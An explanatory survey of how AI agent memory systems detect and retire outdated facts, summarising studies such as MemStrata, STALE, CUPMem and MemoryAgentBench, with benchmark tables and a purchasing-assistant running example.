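### Replacing an entry by rule

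*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) argues that similarity can't reliably distinguish a correction from a repetition. In a small set of labelled pairs, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and duplicates had 0.80. At the best threshold, only 67% of the pairs classified as duplicates were duplicates.

Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, compares the parts of a fact instead. The January entry becomes "Halden Paper / invoice currency / dollars", and the bookkeeper's correction becomes "Halden Paper / invoice currency / euros". The subject and relation match but the value differs, so the software does the following:

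1. It gives the January entry an end date and a link to its replacement.
2. It stores the April entry as currently valid.
3. It searches only valid entries and gives the reader their original sentences.

If both values had been "euros", MemStrata would have treated the second statement as a repetition. If no stored entry had the same subject and relation, it would have added a new fact. None of these steps requires a similarity threshold or a language model's judgment. When a statement doesn't fit the form of subject, relation and value, MemStrata relies on similarity and a language model instead.

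Yadav tested the rule on changes to code, settings, software versions and programming interfaces, with 20 to 30 cases of each. The rule was 95% to 100% accurate, compared with 20% to 43% for ordinary similarity search. When the reader had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with similarity search and at most 3% of the time with MemStrata.

In a variant without replacement, average accuracy on changing facts fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary search. Another variant replaced contradictory facts but also merged similar ones to save space. Its accuracy was 62% on unchanging facts about a project, compared with 82% for the full system, and 13% on questions about long conversations, compared with 30%. Yadav attributes the lower accuracy to details lost in merging. However, the variant also gave the reader brief reconstructed facts instead of the original sentences,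 so merging may not account for the whole difference.

The test cases were easy to split into three parts, and each fact had only one valid value. If the software labelled January's relation "invoice currency" and April's "payment currency", the rule would leave both entries active. If Halden accepted both euros and pounds, recording one would wrongly retire the other. In a separate StaleBench test that allowed several values at once, stores with one place per fact kept 89% of the valid values, compared with 94% for a store that kept everything and favoured recent entries. Yadav identifies extracting facts from ordinary language as the main obstacle to wider use.

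### A cold that replaced an allergy

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a case where replacement worked as designed but erased a fact that was still true. For the test, software generated facts about invented users, including how long each fact would remain true, and a model then turned them into chats and emails. One user had a permanent allergy, which the memory system filed under "health state", an entry meant for the user's present condition. When the user later caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy in that entry.

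The error is easy to understand because both statements concerned the same person's health, but they answered different questions and both were true. Spencer checked 161 facts and found that the memory system had put 75% in the expected category for how long they would last. A wrong category does no harm until a new fact is filed in the same place. The purchasing assistant could make this mistake if it filed both "Halden delivers on Thursdays" and "Halden is closed this week" under "delivery status".

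Spencer recommends retiring old entries without erasing them. How a system presents the history also affected the answers. On questions about past values, 79 of 81 answers were correct when entries mentioned the previous value in ordinary prose, compared with 72 when the dated versions were separate. A prose entry might read "Halden Paper invoices in euros; it invoiced in dollars until April." This makes it clear that euros replaced dollars, while a separate dollar entry can look like a competing answer. The comparison is small (three runs of 27 questions), but it suggests that a system can keep history without showing every old version as a separate entry.

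### What the benchmark scores measure

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which is often the source of the low scores cited for commercial memory systems on changed facts. The benchmark's conflict test gives the agent a numbered list of statements in which later ones contradict earlier ones, along with the instruction that a higher number means a newer fact. Some questions require one fact, and others require a chain of facts, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

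The table gives results for the longest list, about 262,000 tokens. Zep is a commercial memory service built on Graphiti. The last row, from *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), gives results for a program that parses the statements and keeps only the newest value of each fact.

| Method | One fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 7% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% |
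| BM25 keyword search | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, reading the list directly | 78% | 28% |
| Program that keeps the newest value | 88% | 36% |

Mem0 and Zep had some disadvantages in this comparison. They ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and the experimenters gave them the list in larger pieces than the search methods received, to save money. Their scores are a baseline for 2025 and are weak evidence of how current versions would perform.

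The audit also found that some official answers depended on overwritten statements. In one case, the list first gave New Delhi as India's capital and later replaced it with Grosseto, but the official answer to a related question was still New Delhi. A memory that followed the instructions perfectly would get this wrong. Across all four list lengths, the program answered 80% of the questions correctly, and 67 of its 158 errors were on questions with this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 85% of the questions that the program had solved but only 10% of these 67. Its overall score of 75% therefore understates how well it followed the rule, although it also missed 98 questions that the program got right.

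The more recent *MemTxn* (2026) reports better results on the same lists with a system that controls which versions of an entry a search can return. Across five models, the system scored 17 to 24 points higher than ordinary embedding search on F1, a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones. The gains were larger for single facts than for chains, as one would expect, since hiding an old value does not help the model combine the remaining ones.

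A memory system can score 100% on a test without replacing outdated entries. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), six memory systems all scored 100% on single facts and 17% to 37% on chains, but none used its operations for retiring entries. This test used only the two shorter lists and checked whether the right answer appeared in the top ten results, so an outdated value could appear beside it without lowering the score.

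### Corrections that don't mention the old entry

In these tests, an update usually supplies a new value for the same fact, but people often mention a change without saying what it replaces. If a colleague tells the assistant that the supplier Halden has moved its warehouse from Leeds to Rotterdam, an entry saying that Halden can deliver the same day is probably out of date, even though the two statements share only the supplier's name.

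*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested 400 such cases. In half of them, the new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, as when a user who had lived in Seattle set up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new statement affected the old fact indirectly, as when a user who cycled to work every day later reported a broken leg. The researchers placed both statements in long conversation histories. They then asked whether the old fact still held, posed a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan.

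| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, read the conversation history directly. Gemini was the best model tested and usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it. But when a question assumed the old fact, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?", Gemini usually accepted the assumption. Asking an agent whether an entry is current is therefore a poor test of whether it will stop relying on it.

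LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time for the first two kinds of question. Its weakness was in the earlier step of storing that statement. It found the related old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so better search would have done little about the other 96.7%.

CUPMem, a prototype by the same team, makes the decision when new information arrives. It sorts entries into areas of life, such as health and travel, and looks for old entries in every area that a change might affect. A model then keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks the present state as unknown. After the broken leg, it can mark how the user gets to work as unknown. The reader receives only the entries that the memory still treats as valid, along with warnings about unknown facts.

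CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smallest on ordinary requests, where CUPMem scored well below Gemini. Every test case contained a real conflict, so the test doesn't measure how often CUPMem would retire an entry that was still true. This matters because some changes are temporary, and a user who stops cycling because of a broken leg may start again in the autumn.

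Outdated preferences are a common cause of bad recommendations. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, examined 25 wrong recommendations from the memory system that did best on the recommendation task. In 16 cases, the system had failed to forget an outdated preference, and in seven it had retrieved only some of the relevant preferences. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography.

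In the other tasks, incomplete retrieval was a bigger problem than forgetting. It caused 18 of 25 errors in recalling information and all 25 errors in reasoning. But systems relied more on outdated entries as the history grew longer. The scoring deducted points for using these entries, and the average deduction for six memory systems rose from 18 points after a simulated week to 30 after three months, out of a possible 300.

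### Scheduled clean-up

A memory system can settle conflicts between entries as each statement arrives, or it can review the whole store at intervals, when it has more time to compare entries because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic introduced a periodic review process called "dreaming" as a research preview for Claude Managed Agents in May 2026. Dreaming reads the existing memory and past sessions and produces a new store. According to melodykoh's *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval*, Anthropic says the new store has "stale or contradicted entries replaced with the latest value".

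This could help with an error that the same article describes. An agent paused a set of background jobs and recorded this in one file, but three other files still said the jobs were running. When it later read the contradictory notes, it reported that the jobs were broken. A review of all four files might have found the conflict before the agent acted on it.

*MindMemOS* (2026) gives a worked example of a similar process. Its software groups entries about the same subject, finds two that contradict each other, archives the older one and links the newer one to it. An ordinary search then returns only the newer entry, but the old text can still be inspected. The example comes from MemoryAgentBench, where the newer statement is correct by definition, so it doesn't test whether the software can tell which of two statements to keep.

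A scheduled review also needs evidence that something has changed because, as melodykoh points out, an old fact that nothing in the record contradicts will still look current. Repeated rewriting is also risky. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a model's notes became less useful after many rounds of revision. If the review produces a separate new store, someone can at least compare it with the old one before the agent starts using it.

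Periodic clean-up also leaves old entries in place between runs. If the purchasing assistant cleans its memory every night and the bookkeeper sends a correction at nine in the morning, the assistant may still retrieve the old entry all day. If the clean-up always keeps the latest value, it will replace Halden's real bank account with the one in the impostor's June email.
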